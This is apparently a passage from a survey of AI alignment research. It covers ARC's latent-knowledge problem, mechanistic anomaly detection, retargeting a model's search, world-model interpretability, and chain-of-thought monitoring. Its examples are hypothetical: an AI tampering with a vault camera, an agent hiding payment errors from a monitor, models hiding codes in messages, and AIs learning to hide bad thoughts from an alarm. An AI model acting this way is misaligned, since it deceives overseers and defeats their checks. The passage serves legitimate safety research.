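Christiano and colleagues call the task *ontology identification*, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. In the simplest kind of mismatch, the model represents the world as atoms and people represent it as solid objects. The model's concepts can also be higher-level than ours. For example, a model might predict society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about a messier case, in which the model's concepts are neither lower-level nor higher-level versions of ours and have no short description.

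### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, any tampering it attempts is clumsy, and people label what happened. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly in harder cases.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* reads the predictor's nodes and converts them into the owner's concepts. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

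Write z for the values of the predictor's nodes and v for the video and actions. The direct translator answers T(z) and the human simulator answers H(v). The training loss is the average error when one compares the answers with the labels. In every training case the person is right, so

T(z) = H(v) = label

and both reporters have a loss of zero. They differ only in the last row of this table.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it? |
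|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves an obvious fake | A bad picture of the diamond | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tampers undetectably | The diamond | No | Yes | No |

Labelling errors make the problem worse because they favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose a thief fooled the labellers in 5 of 1,000 cases. The human simulator reproduces all five errors and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator's correct answers in those cases are marked wrong.

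If training produces the human simulator, the owner gains nothing, because the AI will again choose plans that fool people. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the most natural way to answer is to translate the information the predictor already has, and they don't claim that training would produce the simulator. But nothing in the data favours the translator, so they want a method that doesn't depend on luck.

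### Two repairs

One repair is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewer, and then labels the result. For example, the operator might exploit one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could think of. The viewer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this viewer gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

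The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more careful viewer who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. Later, a more capable AI finds an attack that corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows. The simulated viewer can't think of this attack however careful it is, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe. Teaching the operator more science, with AI assistants to speed up the work, helps the operator recognise more attacks but doesn't remove the problem, because the reporter can simulate the best-informed person the training budget can produce, and the predictor may still contain information that this person lacks.

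The other repair leaves the data unchanged and penalises the human simulator for how it works. The predictor computes the video last. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen, which rips an hour later. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone. The human simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, since that determines what a viewer will believe. The developer could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on late parts of the predictor's computation, and for the computing it does itself.

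Penalising the reporter's computation fails if the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. For example, a thief might first tamper with the camera so that no clue can ever appear, and then take the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he has tampered with the camera, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but where the diamond will be is still undecided. A reporter asked whether the diamond will be there can save computation by answering "yes" as soon as it can show either that it will be or that the owner will think so. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty favours it, and the reporter will wrongly answer "yes" when this thief takes the diamond.

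Christiano and colleagues thought penalties on computing time were more promising than these two stories might suggest. They couldn't rule out a set of training questions for which honest translation would be the fastest way to get every answer right.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

If it is hard to find out what the nodes mean, one might try to do without their meanings. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out a later plan of this kind. The plan is to define "explanation" formally, find an explanation for some important behaviour of a model, and check whether each new instance of the behaviour happens for the reason the explanation gives.

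In the vault, the predictor often predicts that the camera will show a diamond. Researchers would look for an explanation of these predictions in cases where they trust that nobody tampered. When a new plan also leads to a predicted diamond, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction. If the predictor reached it in a different way, they would reject the plan. This check, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, would not require them to know that the usual process means "the diamond is there".

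The explanation does not have to be readable by a person, and ARC considers finding any explanation at all much easier than finding one that a person can understand. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion parameters, and an explanation of one of its behaviours might be about as long. A person could not use an explanation of that length, but a computer might be able to search for it while training the model. With a formal definition of an explanation, a computer could score candidates, which makes the search a well-defined problem even if it is very hard.

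ARC regarded finding the explanations as the main risk, because it had no simple reason to think this step was feasible. There might also be no efficient way to tell good plans from tampering, in which case even a developer with a correct label for every training example couldn't train an honest reporter. In a real sense, the model then wouldn't "know" about the tampering. ARC had neither a strong argument against this possibility nor a convincing example of it.

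The visitor who wrote *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) found that the original problem made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. In 2025 ARC adopted a goal that it could measure. Let M be a model, D the distribution of inputs it will receive, and C a detector that outputs 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The developer wants to know

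p = 𝔼[C(M(x))], for inputs x drawn from D

which is the probability of a catastrophe. The usual method is *sampling*: run the model on many random inputs and count. If catastrophes are rare, this takes far too long. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which the detector outputs 1 only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Then p is 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to measure it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each separately and multiply, using about three million inputs in all.

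ARC wants an algorithm that calculates such estimates from the model's weights and an explanation of their structure. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", which ARC admits it can't yet define. Roughly, this means the algorithm may never assume that the inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose the possible inputs are all strings of n bits, a rough argument from the weights suggests an average output of 0, and a hundred inputs are checked and all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 for large n, until an explanation showed why the other inputs should also give 1. This is reasonable for a model that may be behaving well only while someone is checking, though it looks perverse for an ordinary program.

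ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for every type of network, some mechanistic algorithm given a suitable explanation can do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. The explanation can be about as large as the network. ARC hopes that an algorithm that always matches sampling will do much better on trained networks, since they have more structure to exploit.

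The clearest success so far is in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a plain network of successive layers. The method starts from a description of how the inputs vary, calculates approximately how the first layer's activations vary as a result, and continues layer by layer to the output, without running any inputs through the network. For an error of about ε in a network with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new method takes time proportional to n/ε² if the network is wide enough and ε is small enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

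These networks, however, have random weights and have learned nothing, so they have no latent knowledge to elicit. Results on trained networks are much more modest. *Low probability estimation* describes an earlier attempt by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models with one to four layers. Methods that looked inside the model did better than simple sampling but worse than more sophisticated methods that didn't look inside. ARC's *AlgZoo* covers trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters and examines three of them. ARC fully understands the smallest of the three but not the largest.

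Christiano came back to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he says that if he gives GPT-5.6 randomly generated maths problems, the only way to find out how many it solves is to run it. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of such models exist, but more likely than not that finding them is much harder than training the model. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will know within a year.

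Researchers have also asked whether an explanation would cover the right things. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a sceptic points out that an explanation of limited size has to leave things out, and that a search that keeps whatever matters to the model's performance might omit its scheming, which needn't affect performance. Someone who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now has much clearer and bolder answers to most of these questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

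Estimating how often a model fails is also a different task from determining whether a particular video shows a real diamond. Mechanistic anomaly detection was meant for the second task, and it is less developed than failure estimation. A researcher at ARC writes that nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture, and that it is mostly on hold while ARC works on estimation.

### Deciding what counts as bad

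Suppose somebody solves all this and the owner has an honest reporter. It reports that one plan will keep the diamond safe by locking a cleaner in the vault overnight. The owner now knows all the relevant facts but still has to judge whether the plan is acceptable.

ARC's plan needs this judgement in mathematical form, because the detector C must give every output a score. The ARC researcher says the definition can be slow and impractical as long as it is exact. The researcher considers finding this definition the most neglected part of the agenda, and notes that people have failed for centuries to capture morality in a short set of precise rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly finds that most studies treat understanding a model and specifying what it should do as separate problems, and that nobody yet knows how the first can help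 with the second.

The best reply is that the overseer may not need a theory of what is good. Christiano and colleagues suggest scoring possible futures by whether people stay safe and keep their options open, and leaving harder questions for those people to settle later. The overseer would then need only mundane facts. For example, learning that the cleaner is locked in would be enough to reject the plan without any moral philosophy.

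Leaving questions until later works well for disasters, which are usually easy to recognise once people know the facts, but less well for small trade-offs, such as the coding agent's filter that makes serious errors easier to see but loses one payment alert a week. It also creates a new problem, because the AI can satisfy people's later judgement either by improving the world or by influencing the judgement. The ARC researcher describes telling these apart as a real technical problem. An honest reporter could help here too, but "Is this plan manipulating the owner?" is a much less straightforward question than "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

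### Knowing what to do about it

Some people in the AI industry argue that an AI would have to think about deceiving its operators at least once before doing it, and that somebody reading its thoughts would notice. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) answer that nobody can read the thoughts well enough. They then ask what anyone would do after catching a bad thought.

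Training the AI until the alarm stops may just teach it to hide the thought, as earlier sections described. Yudkowsky and Soares add a reason to expect this. If the AI's preferences differ from its operators', the thought is correct, because the AI could get more of what it wants by subverting them. An AI that is good at spotting every other kind of useful opportunity will tend to spot this one too. Training away the thought doesn't remove the opportunity or the AI's ability to find it.

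Yudkowsky and Soares compare detecting deception in an AI with noticing the false answers that language models confidently make up. Everyone can see these answers, but no engineer knows exactly which mechanisms produce them or how to remove those mechanisms. Developers with an alarm for deception would similarly learn that an AI has the wrong goals, but not how to build one with the right goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect careless developers to retrain until the alarm stops going off, and they conclude that humanity should back off from building such systems.

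In the vault example, though, finding the problem is enough to deal with it. If 99 of 100 good-looking plans tamper with the camera, an honest reporter exposes the 99, and the AI carries out the remaining one. No one has to change what the AI wants, because the predictor only predicts and the search chooses plans by people's ratings. If the system proposing the plans has its own aims, rejecting its plans doesn't change those aims. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is about such systems. Christiano and colleagues accept that even a perfect reward might produce an AI that behaves well in training and catastrophically afterwards. They hope that a technique for favouring the honest reporter would also favour honest agents, since both cases require the developer to choose between two systems with the same training score.

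Detecting misalignment can also be useful without a way to fix it. It can persuade a developer to withhold a model, or give regulators a reason to act. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano lists benefits like these but agrees that people who detect misalignment may have no great response. They can put more work into existing methods, which may have stopped working, or slow down, which becomes harder the longer it lasts.

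ARC's response would be to use explanations in training. If researchers can explain why a model does well, they may be able to predict how it will behave in situations that training didn't cover. They might predict, for example, that it will tell the truth only when it believes it is in training. They could then train the model to improve this predicted behaviour as well as its visible behaviour. This directly answers "what then?", but it works only if the predictions stay accurate while the developer trains against them. An overseer who can only read a finished model doesn't have such predictions, so Yudkowsky and Soares are largely right about that case.

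### Translating wishes into the model's terms

The reporter translates the model's concepts into ours. An overseer who wants the AI to do something must also translate in the other direction. In *Alignment as Translation*, Wentworth isolates this problem with a thought experiment in which data and computing power are unlimited.

With unlimited data and computing power, software could model the physical world almost perfectly, down to the molecules, and could answer any question put in those terms. But people usually want things like an oak tree in the garden, rather than particular molecules in particular places. Nothing in the software's model is labelled "oak tree", and the software doesn't need such a label because it can make better predictions by tracking the parts of the tree individually. Somebody still has to specify what an oak tree is in terms of molecules. Wentworth considers this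 the central problem of alignment.

Wentworth considers several ways to build the translation software and finds the same gap in each. Programmers could write the specification by hand, but they would need a definition of "tree" that nobody has. They could show the software many examples of trees, but it may not generalise from them as people would. Wentworth compares this to teaching English to Korean speakers by pointing at trees and saying "tree", without telling them that they are supposed to be learning a language. Programmers could also reward good translations, but somebody would have to check them, which is no easier than specifying the goal.

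The last option is to have the AI do the translating. This makes the problem much smaller, because people need to convey only one instruction themselves, the equivalent of "please learn this language". But the AI can't help with that first instruction, and if it is conveyed wrongly, everything after it will go wrong too.

A reader of the essay answered that the first translation needn't be perfect. If it is 95% right, the AI works slowly, and its actions can be undone, people can use the AI to help produce a better translation, and repeat. Wentworth replied that nearly identical requests can differ in important ways. For example, people can ask the AI how it would express something, or how they ought to express it. The answers will usually match, so a translation that is 95% right may not distinguish the two requests, and tests may not show that the AI has mistaken one for the other. He expects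 most of the risk to come from rare errors like this. The reader expected repeated correction to catch them, but admitted to having no good argument for that.

Another reply is that the thought experiment leaves out limits on computing power, which make translation easier. Real computers can't track every molecule, so a real model needs shortcuts such as the concept "tree". A model trained on human text also has to predict what people say about trees, and our concepts are very useful for that. Some researchers go further and expect most capable learners to arrive at similar concepts, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth agrees that limited systems will use higher-level concepts, but points out that this helps only as far as those concepts match ours. Christiano and colleagues also allowed in 2021 that language models might think mostly in human concepts, in which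 case researchers would only have to locate them.

If so, the worst kinds of ontology mismatch will never arise, and much of Wentworth's problem will go away. It would still be unclear whether the reporter is a direct translator or a human simulator. A model trained on a great deal of human writing has learned about diamonds, which makes the direct translator easier to find, but it has also learned what people say and believe about diamonds, which makes the human simulator easier to find too. If the model's output states that the diamond is on the pedestal, that statement may reflect the model's knowledge or its prediction of what a person would say.

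## Alignment proposals that presuppose very good interpretability tools

If language models do mostly use human concepts, a developer with good enough tools could train an honest reporter, and could also find the model's concept of what people want and make that the model's goal. John Wentworth and Thane Ruthenis have worked out how a developer might do this. Nobody has the tools their proposals assume, so the proposals are mainly useful for showing which problems would remain even with those tools.

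### Giving the model's planner a new target

Wentworth complains that people who propose ways to align AI systems tend to describe a complicated training scheme, add that it would work much better with great interpretability tools, and then go back to the scheme. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he argues that a developer with great tools could skip the scheme and "just retarget the search" in three steps.

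1. Find the model's internal concept for whatever the developer wants it to aim at, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the part of the model that searches for plans.
3. Rewire that part, or set its input, so that it searches for plans that achieve the chosen concept.

Suppose the coding agent's search looks for ways to get the engineer to accept a patch. The developer finds the agent's concept of what the engineer wants the code to do and makes that the search's target instead. The agent then uses the same planning ability to find repairs that work.

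Alignment researchers often distinguish *outer alignment*, which is choosing a goal that would be good for an AI to pursue, from *inner alignment*, which is making sure the trained AI pursues that goal and not another that happened to earn reward. Retargeting eliminates the inner problem because the developer sets the goal directly, but the developer still has to choose a good goal.

Wentworth expects further difficulties but thinks they are fairly straightforward. The developer will probably have to compose the target from several of the model's concepts, because no single concept will match it. The developer may also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while the search is only partly formed, so that the model never becomes both competent and misaligned. Experiments would have to show which targets a model can express. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" will be easier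 than "human values".

He doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Ideally, an AI aimed slightly off the target would still accept correction. The target would also have to keep its meaning as the AI learns and its concepts change.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The first step assumes that the model has a concept close to the one the developer wants. Wentworth bases this on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that the useful ways of summarising the world depend mostly on the world and not on who summarises it. Distant parts of the world affect each other only through a small amount of information, because noise wipes out the rest. Anyone who wants to predict one part from another needs only that information, so different learners should arrive at the same summaries.

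Ruthenis gives a more exact version in *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025). Let x₁ to xₙ be the low-level parts of a system and Λ a summary of it. The parts should be independent of each other once Λ is known:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × … × P(xₙ | Λ)

Λ should also consist of information that each part carries. For example, if a biased coin is tossed 10,000 times, either half of the tosses is enough to estimate the bias quite precisely. Once a learner knows the bias, seeing the first half doesn't help it predict the second. A person and a neural network that both learn to predict the tosses well must both represent the bias, however different they are otherwise.

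It is much less clear that "what the user intends" is like the bias of a coin. One commenter on Ruthenis's work points out that people will understand an AI's concept only if there is a natural abstraction to learn, the AI devotes enough capacity to learning it faithfully, and people can grasp it. The commenter expects these conditions to hold for trees and dogs. Another commenter is very optimistic about finding an AI's concept of a chair but very pessimistic about finding its concept of human values.

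Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't determine the model's goals. Two chess players can see a position in the same terms and want opposite results. So the overseer still has to make the model aim at the shared concept.

Wentworth has kept to this plan. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, his preferred path was still to sort out the theory of agency and abstraction, look through an AI's concepts for a good target, and retarget the search. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he and his colleague David Lorell spent 2023 and 2024 mostly on "natural latents", their mathematical account of summaries like Λ. Shallow Review's overview of the field, *Natural abstractions*, estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

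### Can the search take a new goal?

The second step assumes that training produces a *general-purpose search*, a process that accepts any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for achieving it. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, gives the example of planning a trip to the supermarket. The planner starts with the tightest constraint, usually their calendar, and leaves the choice of shop until later because shops are everywhere. They then remember that frozen food has to go straight home. Wentworth distinguishes this kind of search from generating plans at random and keeping the best.

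A search of this kind breaks problems into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it may first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which it can do by running the same procedure with a different destination. Such a search must therefore be able to take new goals. Wentworth also expects training to favour compact solutions, and one general procedure is more compact than many special ones if the tasks are varied enough.

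In the comments, Ivan Vendrov doubted the argument from compactness because he thought ordinary training favours networks with small weights, which need not be short programs. He also thought the argument from subproblems applied only to networks that feed their results back into themselves, unlike the transformers behind language models. This second doubt is weaker for a model that writes a long chain of thought, since the model reads its own output as it goes. Despite his doubts, the post made Vendrov substantially more inclined to expect search. *Searching for Search*, written later in 2022, is more sceptical. It finds that researchers had very little idea which algorithms networks learn, and no definition of "search" clear enough to let them recognise it.

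A critic of Wentworth's proposal objected that a search might be bad at achieving a new goal even after being successfully retargeted. For example, a strong chess engine retargeted to maximise its number of pawns instead of winning could still look ahead. But it plays well mainly because of specialised rules for judging whether a position is likely to win, and these are useless for the new goal. It would also need a new endgame table. The critic expects trained AIs to depend on such rules too, and therefore to need something like a second training to learn new ones after retargeting.

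Wentworth accepts that training on most tasks will favour specialised rules, but says the resulting AIs won't be generally intelligent, and that the generally intelligent ones will pose most of the risk. Rohin Shah had separately objected that the rules guiding a search are specific to its goal. Wentworth replied that a general search can produce its own rules by relaxing the problem. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the finish to decide which directions to try first. This rule works for any start and finish, and Wentworth thinks most good rules similarly depend much more on the environment than on the goal.

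The maze rule works for different destinations because reaching each one is the same kind of goal, but it doesn't help someone who wants to visit every dead end. The example therefore doesn't settle whether a model trained to earn reward would be any good at doing what its user intends. The critic added that even general planners are better at some goals than others. People are better at gaining status than at building large cubes of iron, though they could do either. A retargeted AI might therefore lose out to AIs that hadn't been retargeted. Another participant thought developers with such tools would retarget every AI that mattered, so even inefficient pursuit of human values would be good enough. That would require developers to cooperate, which interpretability tools can't ensure.

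Shah also asked whether someone who could read and edit an adult human's brain could easily retarget that person, and guessed not. Wentworth guessed that they could, but that the result would be very unlike a normal person because it would pursue a single aim relentlessly. He noted that people constantly take on new goals. For example, within a couple of years, someone he knows had to find housing for 13 people in two days, ship books abroad by Christmas, moderate online debates and prepare April Fools' jokes.

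Shah noted that some part of a person decides what to plan next. If a developer could replace the corresponding part of an AI with a fixed concept without crippling the AI, he was puzzled why training wouldn't already have replaced it with a fixed concept of reward. Wentworth answered that he would change only the outermost goal, and the search would still set goals for its own subproblems. Shah found this design plausible, but still expected AIs to rely mostly on skills tuned to their training, with search playing a minor part.

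The list of odd jobs is good evidence that people have a planner that accepts new goals. It is weaker evidence that they have a single outermost goal to replace, since the same person would presumably drop any of these jobs if it turned out to require something awful.

Another commenter pointed out in Wentworth's favour that if programmers wrote the search themselves, nobody would have to hope that training produces one, though the commenter also noted that an AI's own intentions may be especially hard to find. Researchers can look for the concept "car" by showing the AI cars and seeing which units respond, but they cannot show it a picture of its own intentions.

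### Reading only what the model believes

Ruthenis's *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* assumes tools that can read and edit only the AI's world model. He thinks this is enough because developers could then reward an AI for what happens in the world and not just for what sensors show. For example, the owner of the SmartVault could reward the AI based on where its world model places the diamond.

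Ruthenis suggests three ways to use this. The developer could continue training the AI with the better reward. It could keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker on it, which would have no earlier goals that could interfere. Or it could write a planning algorithm by hand and run it on the world model. Ruthenis thinks this may be feasible because the planner is probably simple compared with the knowledge it uses.

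These options differ in how much of the inner alignment problem they leave unsolved. With further training, the AI may learn to pursue something that merely coincides with the reward, and the developer, who can't read the AI's values, has no way to check. A new decision-maker trained from scratch could go wrong in the same way, although it starts without any bad aims. Only the handwritten planner has a goal that the developer chose directly, and nobody yet knows how to write a good enough general planner.

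All three also need a target. Ruthenis considers several that the world model might contain, including human values, the process by which people work out their values, and *corrigibility*, the disposition to let people correct or stop the AI. Another target is doing what people mean by their instructions, which he calls potentially dangerous but almost certainly achievable with such tools. Anyone who can read an alien world model presumably knows how to translate between its concepts and ours, and could program the AI to translate people's instructions the same way.

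Ruthenis thinks a world model will be easier to read than the rest of an AI, partly because of the natural abstraction hypothesis and partly because so many parts of the AI have to use it. When the coding agent plans a patch, its planner and its habits all have to look up information about payments, monitors and engineers in the world model. They could hardly do so unless the world model stored its concepts in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could read the whole world model at once. He sees no reason to expect a common format inside the AI's habits and goals, which researchers would have to interpret one at a time.

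Ruthenis acknowledges some evidence against his view. In one experiment, researchers changed a language model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model then wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but didn't mention the tower when writing about Rome. In another, changing a fact about cheese didn't change what the model said about particular cheeses. The model's knowledge looks more like a collection of separate associations than a unified world model. Ruthenis suspects that either researchers have missed the unified model or it appears only in more capable AIs.

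He supports the second possibility by arguing that broader tasks require an AI to combine its knowledge. An AI that plays chess and argues with people can keep two separate models if the activities never overlap. But if it argues with its opponent during a game, it can predict the opponent's moves better by noticing that they are upset. This is a good reason to expect some sharing of information, but less reason to expect one store with one format. The editing experiments used older models, so they may not settle the question for current ones either.

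Another objection is that even if the AI has a world model, it may not contain the right target. One commenter notes that an AI can divide up the same world in many ways, so it may learn several rough matches for some of our concepts and never learn others. Developers would therefore have to influence how the AI learns its concepts, as well as read them afterwards. Ruthenis concedes that "human values" may be that muddled, but expects targets like corrigibility to be more definite. He says that if they aren't, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which his essay assumes, is false.

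### A world model without an AI around it

Ruthenis doubts that researchers will solve the full alignment problem in time. His 2025 *Research Agenda* therefore proposes avoiding dangerous AI by building a powerful world model that is readable from the start and contains no agent with goals of its own. People could then study the model to learn, for example, how to interpret neural networks or enhance human intelligence.

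Ruthenis hopes to achieve this through data compression. Suppose a file of 1,000,000 characters describes 1,000 oak trees using 1,000 characters each, and 900 of those characters are the same for every tree. Stating the common part only once reduces the file to 900 + 1,000 × 100 = 100,900 characters, and that common part is in effect a definition of "oak". He expects a powerful enough compression process, run on enough varied data, to identify most useful concepts this way.

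To keep the result readable, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language people already understand, such as Python. A neural network would then be a lengthy way to store anything, because every parameter would add to the length. The best description of the world may need a mathematical language nobody has invented yet. In that case the shortest program would first define that language in Python, and he expects it to do so in small steps people could follow. He compares reading the result to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

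The shortest program may well not be the most readable, as anyone knows who has seen programmers compete to write very short code. Ruthenis expects this problem but thinks practical adjustments can deal with it. A larger gap is that he can't yet say how the compression process would work. He has divided the task into three parts:

- learning a concept from many examples of it, for which he considers the theory well developed
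- recognising a known concept when it appears in different data, as when the front page of a news site describes different events each day, which he understands informally
- sorting raw data into sets of examples from which concepts can be learned

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* reports little work so far on the last of these. The work is hard because sorting the data seems to require the concepts, and learning the concepts requires sorted data. In 2025, *Part 3* estimated that the whole project would take three to five years if things went well, and probably less than ten.

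Steven Byrnes doubts that one can get a good world model without an agent. One could study the world endlessly, down to the wrinkles in shirts, and he thinks only something that wants or cares about things can choose what is worth studying. Ruthenis would make that choice by selecting the data, and would have a human operator combine concepts into inventions. Another critic guessed, with great uncertainty, that a world model people could understand as well as their own would be about as useful as an ordinary AI from four GPT generations earlier. If so, developers would have little reason to prefer it.

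An accurate model of the world would also have to represent people and AIs, and a simulated AI clever enough to realise it was being simulated might try to influence the people reading the model. Ruthenis would start with data about physics and biology that contains no agents. The resulting model would still be useful for medicine, but it couldn't be used to find out what a user intends.

### An AI that doubts its own reasoning

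Ruthenis's *Corrigibility Via Thought-Process Deference* (2022) proposes a way to make an AI accept correction. An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them, but it may lose that reason once it has learned all it can or found another way to reduce its uncertainty. Ruthenis would make the AI doubt its reasoning as well as its goals. If it starts planning to seize the feedback channel, it should doubt that plan and submit it for approval.

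Ruthenis assumes "pretty advanced (but not maximally advanced)" interpretability tools. The developer uses them when the AI is roughly as intelligent as a person, because a weaker AI wouldn't contain the necessary parts and a much stronger one could evade the changes. The tools have to find the AI's general-purpose search. Ruthenis also expects that the AI will already summarise its own planning, because doing so would help it plan better.

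The developer then adds a layer of code around the search. The layer uses the summary of each new plan to estimate the probability that the reasoning behind it is sound, starting by assuming that all the AI's reasoning is bad. If the probability is too low, the layer asks a person for feedback and uses it to change how the AI reasons. Ruthenis would have the search do most of this work, by giving it problems such as "how should the AI ask for feedback?"

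The AI therefore gets stuck at once. Suppose the coding agent makes a plan to fix the payment fault. It assumes the plan is bad and decides to ask the engineer. Asking also requires a plan, which the agent assumes is bad too, so it decides to ask about that plan first. This requires yet another plan, and the agent never sends a question.

Ruthenis suggests two ways to break this loop. In the first, people translate the agent's first few summaries by hand. They read its plan for asking, check that it isn't a trick, and interrupt the loop so that the agent can ask its question, however badly phrased. The loop arises again when the agent plans how to use the answer, and people break it the same way. They repeat this until the agent has reliable methods for explaining its thoughts and learning from feedback. The translation can be slow, since people need it only at the start.

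The second way is to retarget the search on the problem of asking questions honestly. The developer writes an exact instruction, in the AI's own concepts, to translate its thoughts understandably and without manipulation. The AI then doesn't need to ask how it should ask its questions, but the developer needs a much better command of the AI's world model. The developer must also be able to specify an honest translation, which is the problem Christiano, Cotra and Xu were trying to solve.

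After that, the agent should gradually stop asking about familiar kinds of reasoning and continue to ask about unfamiliar ones. This requires a measure of how similar two pieces of reasoning are, and a simple rule shows why that measure matters. Suppose the agent estimates that its reasoning is sound with probability

p = a / (a + 20)

where a is the number of similar cases people have approved, and asks whenever p is below 0.95. (The rule and numbers are invented.) After 500 approved edits to logging code, p is about 0.96 and the agent no longer asks about such edits. If its next edit hides payment errors from the monitor, and the measure counts this as one more logging edit, it goes ahead. If the measure treats hiding errors as a new kind of reasoning, a is 0 and the agent asks. A developer who could state in advance which differences matter would already have solved much of the problem.

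Ruthenis says choosing this measure is still an open problem. Someone also has to decide who gives the feedback, and recognise good translation and learning methods when the AI proposes them. Further ordinary training might destroy the arrangement. A plan might also take effect inside the AI's thinking before the added layer checks it.

One commenter asked why anyone would consider this simpler than other approaches, since it needs "basically perfect interpretability" and others need little or none. Ruthenis answered that he didn't know of a promising approach that needs less. He thinks any AI that is going to become much more capable must be aimed at people very precisely, and that rewards and penalties during training are too crude for that.

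The developer has to read only a few of the AI's thoughts directly, so "perfect" overstates what the plan requires. But the developer has to read those few without error, because the AI uses the methods approved at the start to explain everything that follows. The summaries also have to be complete. If the coding agent's summary doesn't mention the monitor, the engineer will approve the edit, and the approval will make the agent more confident in similar edits.

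### How the three compare

| Proposal | Readability it requires | Write access it requires | Conceptual problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retargeting the search | A legible and faithful account of the target concept and the search, while training is still going on | Setting the goal of the search | Choosing a target that is safe even if slightly wrong |
| World-model interpretability | A legible, faithful and complete account of the world model, but not of plans or values | Editing the world model | Choosing a target, and making the AI pursue it unless people write the planner |
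| Thought-process deference | Faithful and complete summaries of plans, a few of which people translate by hand, and the location of the search | Adding to the world model and building a layer around the search | Deciding which reasoning is similar enough to need no new approval, and who gives it |

Even with better tools, these plans might be unusable, because a model may have no general-purpose search or no unified world model. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth suggests that an AI without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. That may be true of the largest dangers, but an agent that has only learned a habit of moving errors to an unrecorded category can lose a company's payments without searching for anything, and it would have no goal for the developer to replace.

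## Ways to make real models readable, and how far they get

Retargeting a model's search, editing its world model and translating its plans would all require tools that nobody has built yet. Carlsmith groups the ways of making AI more transparent into three routes. *Open agency* builds an agent from parts that may be opaque themselves but communicate in a readable form. *Interpretability* tries to explain the opaque parts. A *new paradigm* replaces today's machine learning with a method whose products people can understand from the start. Developers can combine the routes, and Carlsmith thinks even partial success on one of them would help.

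### Agents built like companies

Carlsmith compares an open agency to a company. Nobody can read the employees' brains, but the company writes its plans in memos, and an auditor can learn a lot from them as long as they reflect what really drives its decisions. The coding agent could similarly be split into one model that diagnoses the payment fault, another that writes the patch and a third that chooses the logging settings. Each would know only what the others had written to it. If hiding the errors required all three models, the plan would probably show up in their messages.

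Plotting between models might not show up in their messages if they hid a code in the wording, or if each could guess what the others would do without being told. Carlsmith suggests paraphrasing the messages to destroy any code, and changing a message to check that the agent's behaviour changes accordingly. Another option is to build the system from models that are too weak to plot. If a company were staffed entirely by copies of GPT-4 writing text that people can read, its owner might be fairly confident that no employee was planning to defect.

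An agency of this kind would probably cost more than an agent whose parts share an unreadable memory. Carlsmith expects the extra cost to grow as developers move more of the important thinking into readable text. He still thinks it may be worth paying, because even occasional, very expensive work from an AI people could trust would help with alignment research.

The main example today is the chain of thought, in which a single model writes to itself. It is usually legible, so most of the research is on whether it is also faithful and how much it leaves out.

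### When a model has to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal misbehaviour. A model may need to write its reasoning down to complete a task, or it may just tend to write it down.

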